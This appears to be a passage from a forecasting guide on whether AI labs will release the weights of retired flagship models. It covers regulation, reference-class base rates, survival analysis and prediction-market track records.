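Meta's framework doesn't rely on marginal risk in this sense. It covers outcomes that attackers could not achieve without general-purpose AI, so the existence of an equally dangerous open model doesn't by itself make Meta's model acceptable. Meta tests comparable models and publishes the results for context, and those results may well reassure its staff. But a better model published by a Chinese lab is not enough reason to assume that an old Meta flagship will pass.

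The argument also becomes less comforting as models improve. The flagships of late 2026, which are far more capable than Grok 3 or GPT-4o, will be the old flagships of 2027 and 2028. If open models keep pace, publishing one of these flagships may still add little risk, but the models people can download will be much more dangerous. If Chinese labs stop publishing their best work, or governments restrict it, the gap between open models and American flagships will widen, and publishing old American flagships will add more risk.

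Safety is therefore a fairly weak reason to expect Grok 3 or GPT-4o to stay closed, but a stronger reason to doubt that labs will open today's best models on a similar schedule. Wang said in October that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. A forecaster who uses the time between Grok 2's launch and the release of its weights to predict when a model launched this autumn will be opened would ignore how much more dangerous the newer model could be.

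### The July letter and Anthropic's position

American companies spent the summer of 2026 trying to keep the government from restricting open weights. On 3 June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a framework to test advanced models before release. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of 24 July, defends open weights and compares open models to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet and many military systems.

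Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counts 235 signatories by 2 August and interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits on safety grounds. The signatories argue that closed models aren't inherently safe either, because outsiders can break into them or misuse them. The letter may have made government restrictions less likely, which would slightly raise the chance that a willing lab can publish its weights.

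Anthropic has doubts about open weights but does not want a ban either. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in developing advanced AI, and Musk and Altman endorsed the idea. If a slowdown led labs to launch successors less often, a lab that waits to replace a flagship before publishing its weights would publish them later.

### The White House framework and what has changed since

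On 4 August administration officials described their testing framework to AI companies. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that companies would submit closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills for voluntary government testing before release, and that American open-weight models would be exempt. People familiar with the plan thought Meta and Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, might not have to submit even their closed models.

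The exemption may not be permanent. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported the next day that officials had told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House planned to share the framework's wording only with companies that might take part, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that the government still had not published it. Outsiders therefore can't check how officials define an open model, or how they would treat a closed model whose lab later publishes the weights.

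Even a wider framework would probably exclude most old flagships, because it applies to models with state-of-the-art hacking skills, and a model that its lab replaced a year ago will rarely have those. The main risk is that reviews, though voluntary, will delay labs that publish quickly, as Meta did. OpenAI delayed its latest tools while officials finished the framework, and executives told Ramkumar that skipping a review would be risky if safety concerns emerged afterwards. Meta published Muse Spark Open ten weeks after the August meeting, so the framework did not prevent at least one large American release.

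Since November, American policy has moved in two directions. On 21 November, Republicans on the House homeland security committee announced a report, written with the House select committee on China, about American companies' dependence on Chinese open models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites the report's figure that 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models in August, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much to use. One of the report's main recommendations is that the United States build up its own supply of open models.

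This gives American labs some political cover to publish weights, but it mostly supports releasing strong new models. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. An old flagship that is large, slow and weaker than Kimi would win back few such customers from Chinese models.

The White House has meanwhile asked companies for more safety work. On 3 December officials met the six companies that had signed voluntary commitments in September, including xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Google. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to the White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). By the end of December they must also announce a timetable for technical controls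 that monitor their models, particularly in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

The quoted statement doesn't forbid publishing weights. But the deadlines fall in the same weeks as any release planned for the new year, and the people who would check an old model may be busy meeting them. A new auditor may also want to review a release that the company can't take back. The commitments therefore look more likely to delay a release by weeks than to prevent it. They also fit hosted models better than published ones, since a company can't monitor a copy on someone else's computer.

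No federal law sets out when an American lab may publish a model's weights, and Tom's Hardware notes that legislation to guide such releases does not yet exist. In a December statement, Nvidia's Jensen Huang defended open models but said both open and closed AI should come with "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards". A forecaster should allow a small chance that new rules will stop a release in the next few months, and a larger one over several years, particularly if someone uses an open model in a serious attack.

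### The EU AI Act

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act already requires companies that offer general-purpose models to document them, but it exempts those that publish truly open-source models from some of this work. If a model poses a "systemic risk", meaning that it is powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale, the full duties apply whatever its licence. According to TechCentral.ie, the European Commission can require assessments before release and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

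Large old flagships may get little from the EU AI Act's open-source exemption because the Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Labs' largest models had begun to pass that level by then. A model's licence can also be an obstacle. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open limits commercial use, which is hard to reconcile with "truly open-source", although TechCentral.ie presents the release as fitting the exemption. xAI's licence for Grok 2 has a similar problem.

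The Act still gives a lab only a modest reason to keep an old model closed. A company that sells the model in Europe has duties under the Act whether or not it publishes the weights. The reason is stronger if the company has withdrawn the model. Under the 2024 text, providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A lab that retires such a model before then may avoid most of the paperwork, but publishing the weights would put the model back on the European market.

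A lab can respond by changing the terms of a release instead of cancelling it. It could choose a more permissive licence to qualify for the exemption, or withhold permission from European users, as Meta did with some of its Llama models. Meta has refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these rules but still published Muse Spark Open. If a lab excluded Europeans, the files would still be online for anyone to copy, but the answer to a forecasting question that requires the weights to be available to everyone could depend on whether a licence restriction counts as making them unavailable.

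## Turning the record into a base rate

A forecaster who has studied a lab's promises, incentives and legal position still needs a starting number. This is usually a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the event happened. The cases the forecaster treats as similar are the reference class. Because there are so few past releases, the choice of reference class affects the answer more than the choice of formula.

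### Choosing the reference class

The most natural reference class is models that, like the model in question, were replaced by their lab while their weights were still closed. This excludes Grok-1, because xAI released its weights before launching Grok-1.5. Of the seven remaining models from xAI and Meta, the companies have published the weights of two, or 29%.

That share is too high for most labs, since xAI and Meta are on the list only because each has opened an old flagship. A fair count would also include six replaced flagships from other companies: OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Google's PaLM, Mistral's first Large model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max. Nobody has reported a release of any of them, so the share falls to two in thirteen. Adding retired Gemini and Claude models would lower it further, but the amount depends on which versions count as flagships. The table assumes ten of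 these flagships, a rough guess.

| Reference class | Published | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced flagships, xAI and Meta | 2 | 7 | 29% |
| The same, plus six from other labs | 2 | 13 | 15% |
| The same, plus ten Gemini and Claude models | 2 | 23 | 9% |
| xAI only | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| Meta only | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| OpenAI only | 0 | 3 | 0% |
| xAI and Meta, promised by name | 2 | 3 | 67% |
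| xAI and Meta, not promised | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| Promised models of any age, all labs | 7 | 8 | 88% |

The last row adds Grok-1 and four models whose labs promised the weights before or around launch: gpt-oss, ERNIE 4.5, Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Moonshot published them on 27 July, according to Global Times' *China's Moonshot AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3*. All four releases were part of a launch, so the 88% is a poor guide to whether a lab will release the weights of an old flagship.

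A narrow class contains closer matches but very few of them, while a broad class contains more cases that match less closely. Forecasters can easily pick whichever class gives the number they already believed. They can guard against this by choosing two or three classes before calculating anything, using only facts known on the day of the forecast, and then checking how far apart the answers are. The 67% is irrelevant to a lab that has promised nothing, and the 9% is much too low for one that has promised a named model.

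### Laplace's rule

OpenAI has published none of its three old flagships in the table, but a forecast of exactly 0% would mean that no evidence could ever change the forecaster's mind. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way round this in the eighteenth century. If k of n past cases ended in a release, the estimated chance for the next one is

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

This gives 20% (1/5) for OpenAI and 40% (2/5) for xAI, which has one release in three. For the seven xAI and Meta models together it gives 33% (3/9), which is close to the raw share because the adjustment matters less with seven cases than with three.

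LessWrong's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* gives an argument for the formula that needs no calculus. Someone rolls a billiard ball along a table and marks where it stops. The mark represents the unknown chance of a release and is equally likely to be anywhere. They then roll one ball for each past case, and a ball that stops to the left of the mark counts as a release. In xAI's case, one ball stopped on the left and two on the right. With the mark, that makes four positions in a row and five gaps where the next ball could stop. Every ordering of randomly rolled balls is equally likely, so the next ball is equally likely to stop in any of the five gaps, two of which are left of the mark.

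The argument depends on the mark being equally likely to be anywhere, so before seeing any cases, the forecaster must consider a 1% chance of release as plausible as a 50% or 99% chance. This starting belief is called a prior. Laplace used the rule to estimate the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow, given 5,000 years of sunrises, and got about 1.8 million to one. But as LessWrong points out, anyone who knows how the sun works has no reason to start out thinking every rate of sunrise equally plausible.

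Old flagships raise the same problem. With no cases, the rule gives 1/2, so a lab that had just replaced its first model would have an even chance of publishing it. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* gives this as the reason the rule usually overestimates the probability of events that have never happened, and recommends starting from a lower probability based on other reference classes or common sense. OpenAI's 20% is probably too high for this reason.

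### Models from one lab are not separate trials

Laplace's rule also treats each model as a separate trial. Zabell (1989) shows that the rule doesn't require an infinite series of trials, so the small number of flagships isn't a problem in itself. But the models must be interchangeable, meaning that it makes no difference which ones were released or in what order.

Flagships from one lab fail that test, because the same few people decide what happens to all of them. If OpenAI's leaders dislike publishing old products, GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o record one decision three times. Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview several members of one household, and they use a standard correction. If a lab has m models, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them, the models carry about as much information as

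m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ at 0 the outcomes are unrelated and all m count in full. With ρ at 1 they are always the same, and the whole lab counts as one case. Nobody can measure ρ from this record, but suppose it is 0.5. Meta's four models are then worth 4/2.5 = 1.6 independent cases, and xAI's three are worth 3/2 = 1.5. The seven models together amount to about three.

Releasing one model can also make a lab less likely to release another. Once Meta had released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, it had almost no reason to release those of version 1.1, which is older and weaker. Version 1.1 stayed closed partly because Meta had opened a better model, so it would be a mistake to count it as evidence that Meta dislikes opening old models.

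### The rule for stretches of time

Most forecasting questions have a deadline, so the forecaster needs the chance of a release within some number of months. If the forecaster counts each month without a release as a failed trial and applies Laplace's rule, the answer depends on the choice of a month as the unit of time. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with two seismologists who have seen no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%.

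The solution is to make the unit as small as possible. Divide the T years without an event into N equal slices, each a failed trial, so that the next t years contain m = Nt/T slices. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that the first of these passes without an event is (N + 1)/(N + 2), the chance for the second is then (N + 2)/(N + 3), and so on. Multiplied together, the terms cancel to leave

(N + 1) / (N + m + 1).

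As N grows, this approaches T/(T + t). The chance of at least one event in the next t years is therefore

t / (T + t).

Since GPT-4 replaced GPT-3 in March 2023, about 3.7 years ago, OpenAI has had an old flagship it could publish. The formula gives a 21% chance (1/4.7) that it will publish one in the next year, and 6% for the next three months.

Sevilla and Erdil also derive a version for events that have already happened S times. They assume events arrive at random at a constant but unknown average rate, and choose a prior for the rate that doesn't change when the unit of time switches from years to months. The chance of no further event in t years is (1 + t/T) raised to the power −(S + 1). If the forecaster started the observation period at the first event, the power is −S, because a period chosen to begin with an event was bound to contain one.

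The two versions give different answers for the whole industry. Since March 2023, two labs have each released the weights of one old flagship, which gives a 51% chance that some lab will do so again within a year. Starting the count in August 2025, when xAI released Grok 2, raises the chance to 68%. Both figures cover any old flagship from any lab, so the chance for a particular model is much lower.

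The formula works badly when the observation period is much shorter than the forecast period. A week after a lab replaces a flagship, it gives a 98% chance of a release within a year, because one week without a release is almost no evidence and the estimate comes almost entirely from the prior. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the formula in this situation or when there is good reason to expect a long wait. They explain that with no past events, the method in effect adds one imaginary success, so it assigns little probability to very low rates.

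A deeper problem is that rules of this kind assume the event will happen eventually, and for many closed models it probably won't. As t grows, t/(T + t) approaches 1, so the formula implies that OpenAI will certainly publish an old flagship if we wait long enough.

### Why finished cases make the wait look short

The two completed releases in the record came 43 and 187 days after the model's successor launched, an average of 115 days. That average is a poor estimate of how long a closed flagship takes to be opened, because four of the five models still closed have already passed 115 days.

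The average delay in the record is too short because some of the slower releases have not happened yet. Suppose a lab publishes half its old models six months after replacing them and the other half after three years. One year after the lab replaces them, the record will include only the six-month releases, so the average delay will appear to be six months, although the true average is 21 months.

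Medical researchers have the same trouble when a trial ends while some patients are still well. If a patient hasn't relapsed after two years, researchers know only that the time to relapse is more than two years. Statisticians call such a case censored. Leaving censored patients out makes a disease look faster than it is, and counting them as cured makes it look milder. In *Survival Analysis Part I*, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) use a lung cancer trial in which 81% of patients relapsed after radiotherapy alone and 69% after radiotherapy with chemotherapy. They warn that these shares can mislead because they ignore how long the patients stayed well. An analysis that included time found that half the patients relapsed within 232 days after radiotherapy alone and within 402 days after the combined treatment.

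### A Kaplan-Meier curve for old flagships

The standard method for censored cases is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It produces a survival curve, which here shows the estimated share of models still closed after a given time. Each model counts only for as long as anyone has observed it.

The estimate changes only on days when a release happens. On each such day, the new estimate is the previous one multiplied by (n − d)/n, the fraction of models that stayed closed. Here n is the number of models still closed and under observation just before that day's releases, and d is the number released. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* (D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues, 2021) works through the same steps for ten hospital patients.

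The clock starts for each model on the day its successor launched, and the record ends on 5 December 2026.

| Days since successor's launch | Model | What happened | Models at risk | Estimated share still closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Published | 7 | 6/7 = 86% |
| 54 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Censored | 6 | 86% |
| 122 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Censored | 5 | 86% |
| 149 | Muse Spark | Censored | 4 | 86% |
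| 187 | Grok 2 | Published | 3 | 6/7 × 2/3 = 57% |
| About 510 | Grok 3 | Censored | 2 | 57% |
| 844 | Grok-1.5 | Censored | 1 | 57% |

The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share published within about six months is 43%, compared with a raw share of 29%. The raw share is lower because it counts three Meta models as failures, although they have not yet been waiting for six months. The Kaplan-Meier method leaves them out of the second step, which is the release of Grok 2. Only three models in the record, including Grok 2, stayed closed for at least 187 days, so that release lowers the curve of models still closed by a third. The curve never falls to 50%, so the median wait cannot be estimated.

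The result also depends on how one counts:

- If Muse Spark Open doesn't count because Meta retrained it, the first step disappears and the estimate falls to 33%.
- If only whole generations count, Meta published Muse Spark three days after launching Muse Wonder, and the other cases are Grok 2 and Grok 3. The estimate rises to 67%.
- Grok 4 could be an eighth case. Infobae's *Elon Musk libera la herramienta de programación de Grok* (2026) dates Grok 4.5 to 8 July 2026, which would make Grok 4 a censored case at 150 days and lower the estimate only to 42%. By contrast, Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen* treated the delayed Grok 5 as Grok 4's successor, in which case Grok 4 hasn't been replaced yet.

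Two of the assumptions that D'Arrigo and colleagues list are doubtful here: that censored cases have the same prospects as those still under observation, and that cases that entered the record early behave like those that entered late. Every model observed beyond 149 days is xAI's, and all the later entries are Meta's. The first step of the curve therefore comes from Meta and the second from xAI, so the combined curve describes neither company. Their third requirement, exact dates, is easier to meet because an error of a day or so wouldn't change the order of the cases.

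Greenwood's formula gives a standard error for the curve. It adds up d/[n(n − d)] for each release, multiplies the sum by the square of the curve's value, and takes the square root:

0.571 × √(1/42 + 1/6) = 0.25.

The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, which puts the share still closed after six months between 8% and 106%. A share cannot exceed 100%, so the formula, which works well for hundreds of patients, is of little use for seven models.

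### Hazard, and how a promise changes it

A survival curve gives the chance that a model stays closed up to a given day. A forecaster who already knows that a model is still closed needs the hazard, which is the chance of release in the next short period, given that it hasn't happened yet. Clark and colleagues describe it as the event rate among those who have survived so far. A forecaster can calculate the survival curve from the hazard at every moment, or the hazard from the curve.

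The simplest assumption is a constant hazard, meaning that a closed model has the same chance of release each month, however long it has been closed. If that chance is 3%, the chance that the model stays closed for a year is 0.97^12, or about 69%, and the chance that it is released is about 31%.

This is a reasonable description of a lab that has promised nothing, but a promise makes the hazard rise and then fall. A release is unlikely long before the promised date, because the lab is still preparing the files or has no reason to hurry. It becomes likely around the date and for a few weeks after, since labs often run late. If nothing has been released by then, the most likely explanations are a serious obstacle or a loss of interest, and the hazard falls. Clark and colleagues give tuberculosis as a medical example of this pattern.

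Suppose a lab promises a model in about six months. As an invented example, let the monthly hazard be 1% for the first four months, then 5%, 15%, 20%, 15%, 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%. This gives a 55% chance of release within the year. A constant hazard of 6.4% a month gives the same total, but the two forecasts differ greatly for dates earlier in the year.

| If still closed after | Chance in the next three months, hazard peaking near the promised date | Chance in the next three months, constant hazard |
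|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 3% | 18% |
| 5 months | 42% | 18% |
| 9 months | 7% | 18% |

A forecaster who assumed a constant hazard would greatly overestimate the chance of release at the start and after the deadline had passed, and underestimate it in between.

The record supports the general shape of the curve but can't supply the figures. When labs eventually kept a promise, they were at most 98 days late, which suggests that the hazard drops within a few months of a missed date. It could rise again if a new promise, a lawsuit or the launch of another model revives a release that seemed abandoned, so forecasters should revise the curve after such an event.

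### Models that will never come out

The hazards so far leave open whether a release will ever happen. For old flagships, it is better to account explicitly for the never-release share, the fraction that will stay closed however long anyone waits.

Medical statisticians use the same idea in cure models, which allow for patients who will never relapse. Yuen and Musta (2026), in *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, give the basic version. For releases, let p be the chance that a model ever comes out, so the never-release share is 1 − p. Let F(t) be the fraction released by time t among the models that do come out. The chance that a particular model is out by time t is then pF(t), which levels off at p instead of rising to 1.

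Now suppose that time s has passed and the model is still closed. The forecaster wants the chance of a release by some later time t. It takes three steps to find:

1. The chance of a release between s and t, judged from the start, is pF(t) − pF(s), or p[F(t) − F(s)].
2. The chance of no release by s, also judged from the start, is 1 − pF(s). This covers both the models that will never come out and those that will come out later.
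3. Dividing the first by the second limits the calculation to cases in which the model is still closed at s.

The result is

P(release by t, given none by s) = p[F(t) − F(s)] / [1 − pF(s)].

As an invented example of the formula, suppose labs will eventually publish 60 of 100 old flagships, so p is 0.6. They publish 30 in the first six months, 18 in the next six, 9 in the six after that and the last 3 by the end of the second year. After a year, 52 models are still closed, including the 40 that labs will never publish. Labs will publish 9 of those 52 in the next six months, so a model still closed after a year has a 9/52 chance, or 17%, of coming out in that time.

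| Months without a release | Models still closed | Chance in the next six months | Chance of ever coming out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30% | 60% |
| 6 | 70 | 26% | 43% |
| 12 | 52 | 17% | 23% |
| 18 | 43 | 7% | 7% |

The probability of a release falls as time passes without one, even though nothing about any individual model has changed. It falls because models that were going to be released keep leaving the group, while the 40 that will never be released stay in it.

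The chance of a release in the next few months can rise even as the chance that it ever happens falls. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) imagine a tourist waiting at 11:30 p.m. for a bus that may have stopped running. The chance that it still runs is 60%, and if it does, it is equally likely to arrive in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. If the bus hasn't come by 11:55, the chance that it will come at all has fallen to 20%, but the chance that it will come in the next five minutes has doubled from 10% to 20%, because only one interval is left.

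As the promised date for a release approaches, the chance that the lab will ever release the model can fall while the chance that it will do so in the coming month rises. Once the date passes, both chances fall, because the lab has no final deadline and the remaining probability spreads over an indefinite future.

### Estimating the never-release share

If a survival curve goes flat and stays flat, its height estimates the never-release share. The curve for old flagships goes flat at 57% after 187 days, which would put p at 43%. But Yuen and Musta stress that this works only when observation has lasted long enough to capture almost every release that will ever happen. One test they suggest is whether less than 1% of the eventual events are still to come. If observation stops too early, the estimate of the never-release share is too high.

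Only Grok 3 and Grok-1.5 have been observed for more than 187 days, so such a test is impossible. If xAI published Grok 3 tomorrow, the curve would drop from 57% to 29% in one step.

Even a large sample can mislead if observation stops during a quiet period. In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) simulated 5,000 cases in which everyone would eventually have the event, but the hazard rose and fell in waves. When they stopped observing during a quiet spell, the curve appeared to level off at about 55%, and the standard tests indicated that the plateau was real and that observation had lasted long enough. With longer observation, the curve appeared to level off at about 25%, although the true value was zero. If labs publish old models mainly around launches or public disputes, a long quiet period could similarly look like a permanent refusal.

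Putter and Andersen prefer to ask what happened to the cases that didn't have the event. In a study of leukaemia patients, a cure model made older people look slightly more likely to be cured of relapse, when in fact more of them had died before they could relapse. An old flagship model can likewise lose its chance of release because the lab deletes the weights, closes down or publishes a better version. A forecaster can watch for these outcomes directly instead of inferring them from the absence of a release.

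The uncertainty about p matters most for distant deadlines. A model that will never come out and one that will come out in ten years will both stay unreleased over the next three months, so a forecast of the near-term hazard can be sensible even if p is unknown. A forecast of whether a lab will ever publish a model depends entirely on p.

### How wide the uncertainty is, and what pooling does

For two releases among seven models, the exact 95% confidence interval for the underlying share is 4% to 71%. For two among thirteen, it is 2% to 45%. Both calculations assume independent cases, so the realistic ranges are wider. Changing the formula doesn't remove this uncertainty, and a base rate quoted to the nearest percentage point implies more precision than the record supports.

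The most useful remedy is to borrow information from other labs. Laplace's rule starts every lab at 50% and gives that starting point the weight of two imaginary cases. A forecaster can choose a more realistic starting share, q, and a different weight, w. For a lab with k releases among n models, the estimate becomes

(k + wq) / (n + w).

Setting q to 1/2 and w to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. A more sensible value for q is 15%, the share for the thirteen flagships.

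| Lab | Own record | Laplace's rule | Pooled, w = 4 | Pooled, w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 1 of 3 | 40% | 23% | 18% |
| Meta | 1 of 4 | 33% | 20% | 17% |
| OpenAI | 0 of 3 | 20% | 9% | 13% |
| A lab with no record | 0 of 0 | 50% | 15% | 15% |

The weight w represents how similar the labs are. The larger it is, the further each lab's estimate moves from its own record towards the industry's share. With decades of data, one could estimate w from how much labs differ, but here it is a judgement. Meta and OpenAI have different incentives, which favours a small w. The method counts each lab's models twice, once in its own record and once in the industry's share, so it slightly overstates the evidence.

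These pooled figures leave out promises and count models that a lab replaced only weeks ago as failures, so they are too low for a named model with a recent promise. They are better suited to an old flagship that nobody has promised to release. For such a model they give a chance of roughly 10% to 25%, far below the even odds that Laplace's rule gives a lab with no record. A single new release would still shift the figures noticeably. If any lab released the weights of one of the eleven flagships that are still closed, the industry's share would rise from 15% to 23%.

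## Prediction markets on weight releases

A forecaster can check a base rate against public forecasts. On a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that pays $1 costs 55 cents, the traders are treating the event as about 55% likely. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, and Manifold uses a play currency called mana. Metaculus users state probabilities instead of trading shares, and the site combines them.

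Few public forecasting questions have been about releasing the weights of old flagship models. The known ones cover GPT-3, GPT-4, Grok 2 and Grok 3. No such question is known for GPT-4o or Muse Spark 1.2, although Polymarket traders bet in 2026 on when newer models from OpenAI and Meta would launch. The busiest questions about weights concerned gpt-oss, a new model, so they are better evidence about how traders treat a lab's promise than about old flagships.

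### GPT-3 and GPT-4

In Metaculus' *Will OpenAI open-source GPT-3 before 2024?*, 77 forecasters settled on 1%, and the answer was no.

Traders were almost as doubtful about GPT-4. On 31 January 2025, prices in Manifold's *When will GPT-4 be open-sourced?* implied a 3% chance of a release in 2025, 9% in 2026 and 86% later or never. Only 13 people had traded. OpenAI did not release GPT-4's weights in 2025, and fewer than four weeks of 2026 remain.

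On the same date, the time-based version of Laplace's rule would have given about a 33% chance that OpenAI would release the weights of one of its old flagship models by the end of 2025. The traders' 3% was for GPT-4 alone, but that hardly explains the gap, since nobody had a strong reason to expect GPT-3 instead. The traders presumably knew that OpenAI had not promised a release and had a business to protect, which the formula doesn't account for.

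### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way of scoring weather forecasts in 1950 that forecasting sites still use. Write the forecast as a number f between 0 and 1, and the outcome o as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is

(f − o)².

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question.)

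Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If the true chance of the event is p, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term (f − p)² is the penalty for a wrong forecast, and it is zero only when f equals p. The term p(1 − p) is the part of the score due to luck. It equals 0.25 for an event with an even chance, so even a perfect forecaster gets a poor score on such questions.

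### OpenAI's open model

On 31 March 2025, Altman promised an open-weight model. A week later, 36 people had traded on Manifold's *When will OpenAI release an open source model?*, which had a separate price for each deadline. The chance of a release in a single month is the price for that month's deadline minus the price for the previous deadline.

| Deadline | Price on 7 April 2025 | Implied chance for the last month before it | Outcome | Brier score |
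|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before May | 8% | April: 8% | No | 0.01 |
| Before June | 59% | May: 51% | No | 0.35 |
| Before July | 62% | June: 3% | No | 0.38 |
| Before August | 79% | July: 17% | No | 0.62 |
| Before September | 87% | August: 8% | Yes | 0.02 |
| Before October | 86% | September: −1% | Yes | 0.02 |
| Before November | 84% | October: −2% | Yes | 0.03 |
| Before December | 84% | November: 0% | Yes | 0.03 |
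| Before January 2026 | 90% | December: 6% | Yes | 0.01 |

OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August, though these prices implied only an 8% chance of a release that month. Traders were right that the model would come out in 2025, but they expected it far too soon.

The prices are also inconsistent with each other. Any model released before September has been released before October, so the October price shouldn't be lower. There was no good reason to think a release in May was seventeen times as likely as one in June. Most likely, somebody bought shares in the June deadline and nobody corrected the other prices.

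All nine scores depend on one release date, so they amount to one test. They average 0.16, which is better than 0.25, but the four deadlines that passed without a release average 0.34 and the five later ones average 0.02. If the question's creator had listed six more months of 2026, the overall average would have improved again without anyone forecasting better.

Traders did better once OpenAI gave them news. On 12 July, the day after Altman's second postponement, 33 people had traded on Manifold's *What will be true of OpenAI's open-weight model?*. They put the chance of a release in August at 68%, later in the year at 29%, and in July at 3%. But a related Manifold question stood at 88% for a release before September, while the June, July and August options in the first question added up to 72%. The two questions cover almost the same event, so thin trading explains the 16-point gap better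 than anything about OpenAI does.

Polymarket drew far more money. Its market on whether OpenAI would release a model by the end of June 2025 had 666 traders and $528,000 of trading, according to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades. The markets for the August and year-end deadlines had 537 and 500 traders. Prices from the spring would be more useful than Manifold's, but Struct lists only the last trades, nearly all at more than 99 cents for the correct answer. The outcome was almost certain by then, so scoring those trades would not show how well the market forecast it.

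A fair score needs a price from a date chosen in advance, because someone who picks the date afterwards can make the market look good or bad. On 17 May 2026, Polymarket's *Will OpenAI release a new frontier model by...?* gave an 83% chance of a launch by 30 June. By 23 June the price was 15%, according to Orrery's *Will OpenAI release a new frontier model on or before June 30*. If the answer was no, the May price would score 0.69 and the June price 0.02.

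### Grok 3

Manifold's *When will Grok 3 weights become publicly available?* is the closest match to the forecasts in this reference, because it concerns an old flagship whose owner had promised to publish it. On 19 April 2026, about eight weeks after the date Musk had suggested, 12 people had traded and the prices were:

| Release date | Price |
|---|---|
| 23 August to 31 December 2025 | 1.3% |
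| January to March 2026 | 6% |
| April to June 2026 | 55% |
| After 1 July 2026 | 38% |

xAI is not known to have published any Grok 3 weights since, so the 55% forecast scores 0.30.

The forecast had some basis. Grok 2's weights had come out at most 98 days late, and the same delay for Grok 3 would have put its release around 1 June. Musk had also said "Yes" in February. But the traders treated the promise as stronger evidence than the silence that followed it.

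The two periods that had already ended still had a combined price of 7%, although it should have been close to zero. Removing them raises the chance for April to June to 59%. The 38% includes the chance of no release at all as well as a late one, because there was no separate option for "never".

In total, 12 people had traded 617 mana on this question. Manifold offers new users 1,000 mana, so one newcomer could have outspent all of them combined. An even smaller Manifold market, *If OpenAI open-sources o3-mini, will it open-source an even more powerful model*, showed 66% after two people had traded 42 mana. A single purchase made up 40 of that, so the 66% is closer to one person's opinion than to a market price.

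### What a few thin markets can show

The table covers several other questions about weights and launches that have had a clear outcome. The scores are based on what happened, which may differ from how each platform settled the question.

| Question | Date of price | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 open before 2024 | Final | 77 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
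| GPT-4 open in 2025 | 31 January 2025 | 13 | 3% | No | 0.001 |
| gpt-oss out in August 2025 | 12 July 2025 | 33 | 68% | Yes | 0.10 |
| gpt-oss under an MIT or Apache licence | 12 July 2025 | 33 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| OpenAI open model above 8 billion parameters by end of 2026 | 2 August 2025 | 14 | 97% | Yes | 0.001 |
| OpenAI open model of about 120 billion parameters | 2 August 2025 | 11 | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |
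| Grok 5 launched by 1 August 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 9 | 64% | No | 0.41 |
| Grok 3 weights out in April–June 2026 | 19 April 2026 | 12 | 55% | No | 0.30 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 launched by 15 September 2026 | 17 August 2026 | Not listed | 43% | Yes | 0.32 |

The two forecasts from 2 August 2025 come from Manifold's *OpenAI releases open-source model exceeding 8B parameters by EOY2026?* and *Will OpenAI's open source model have 120B params?*. The Grok 5 price comes from Manifold's *xAI (props)*, and the Muse Spark price comes from Orrery's *Next Meta Muse Spark (1.3+) released by September 15, 2026?*. The Orrery question tracked a Polymarket question with only $33 available to trade against.

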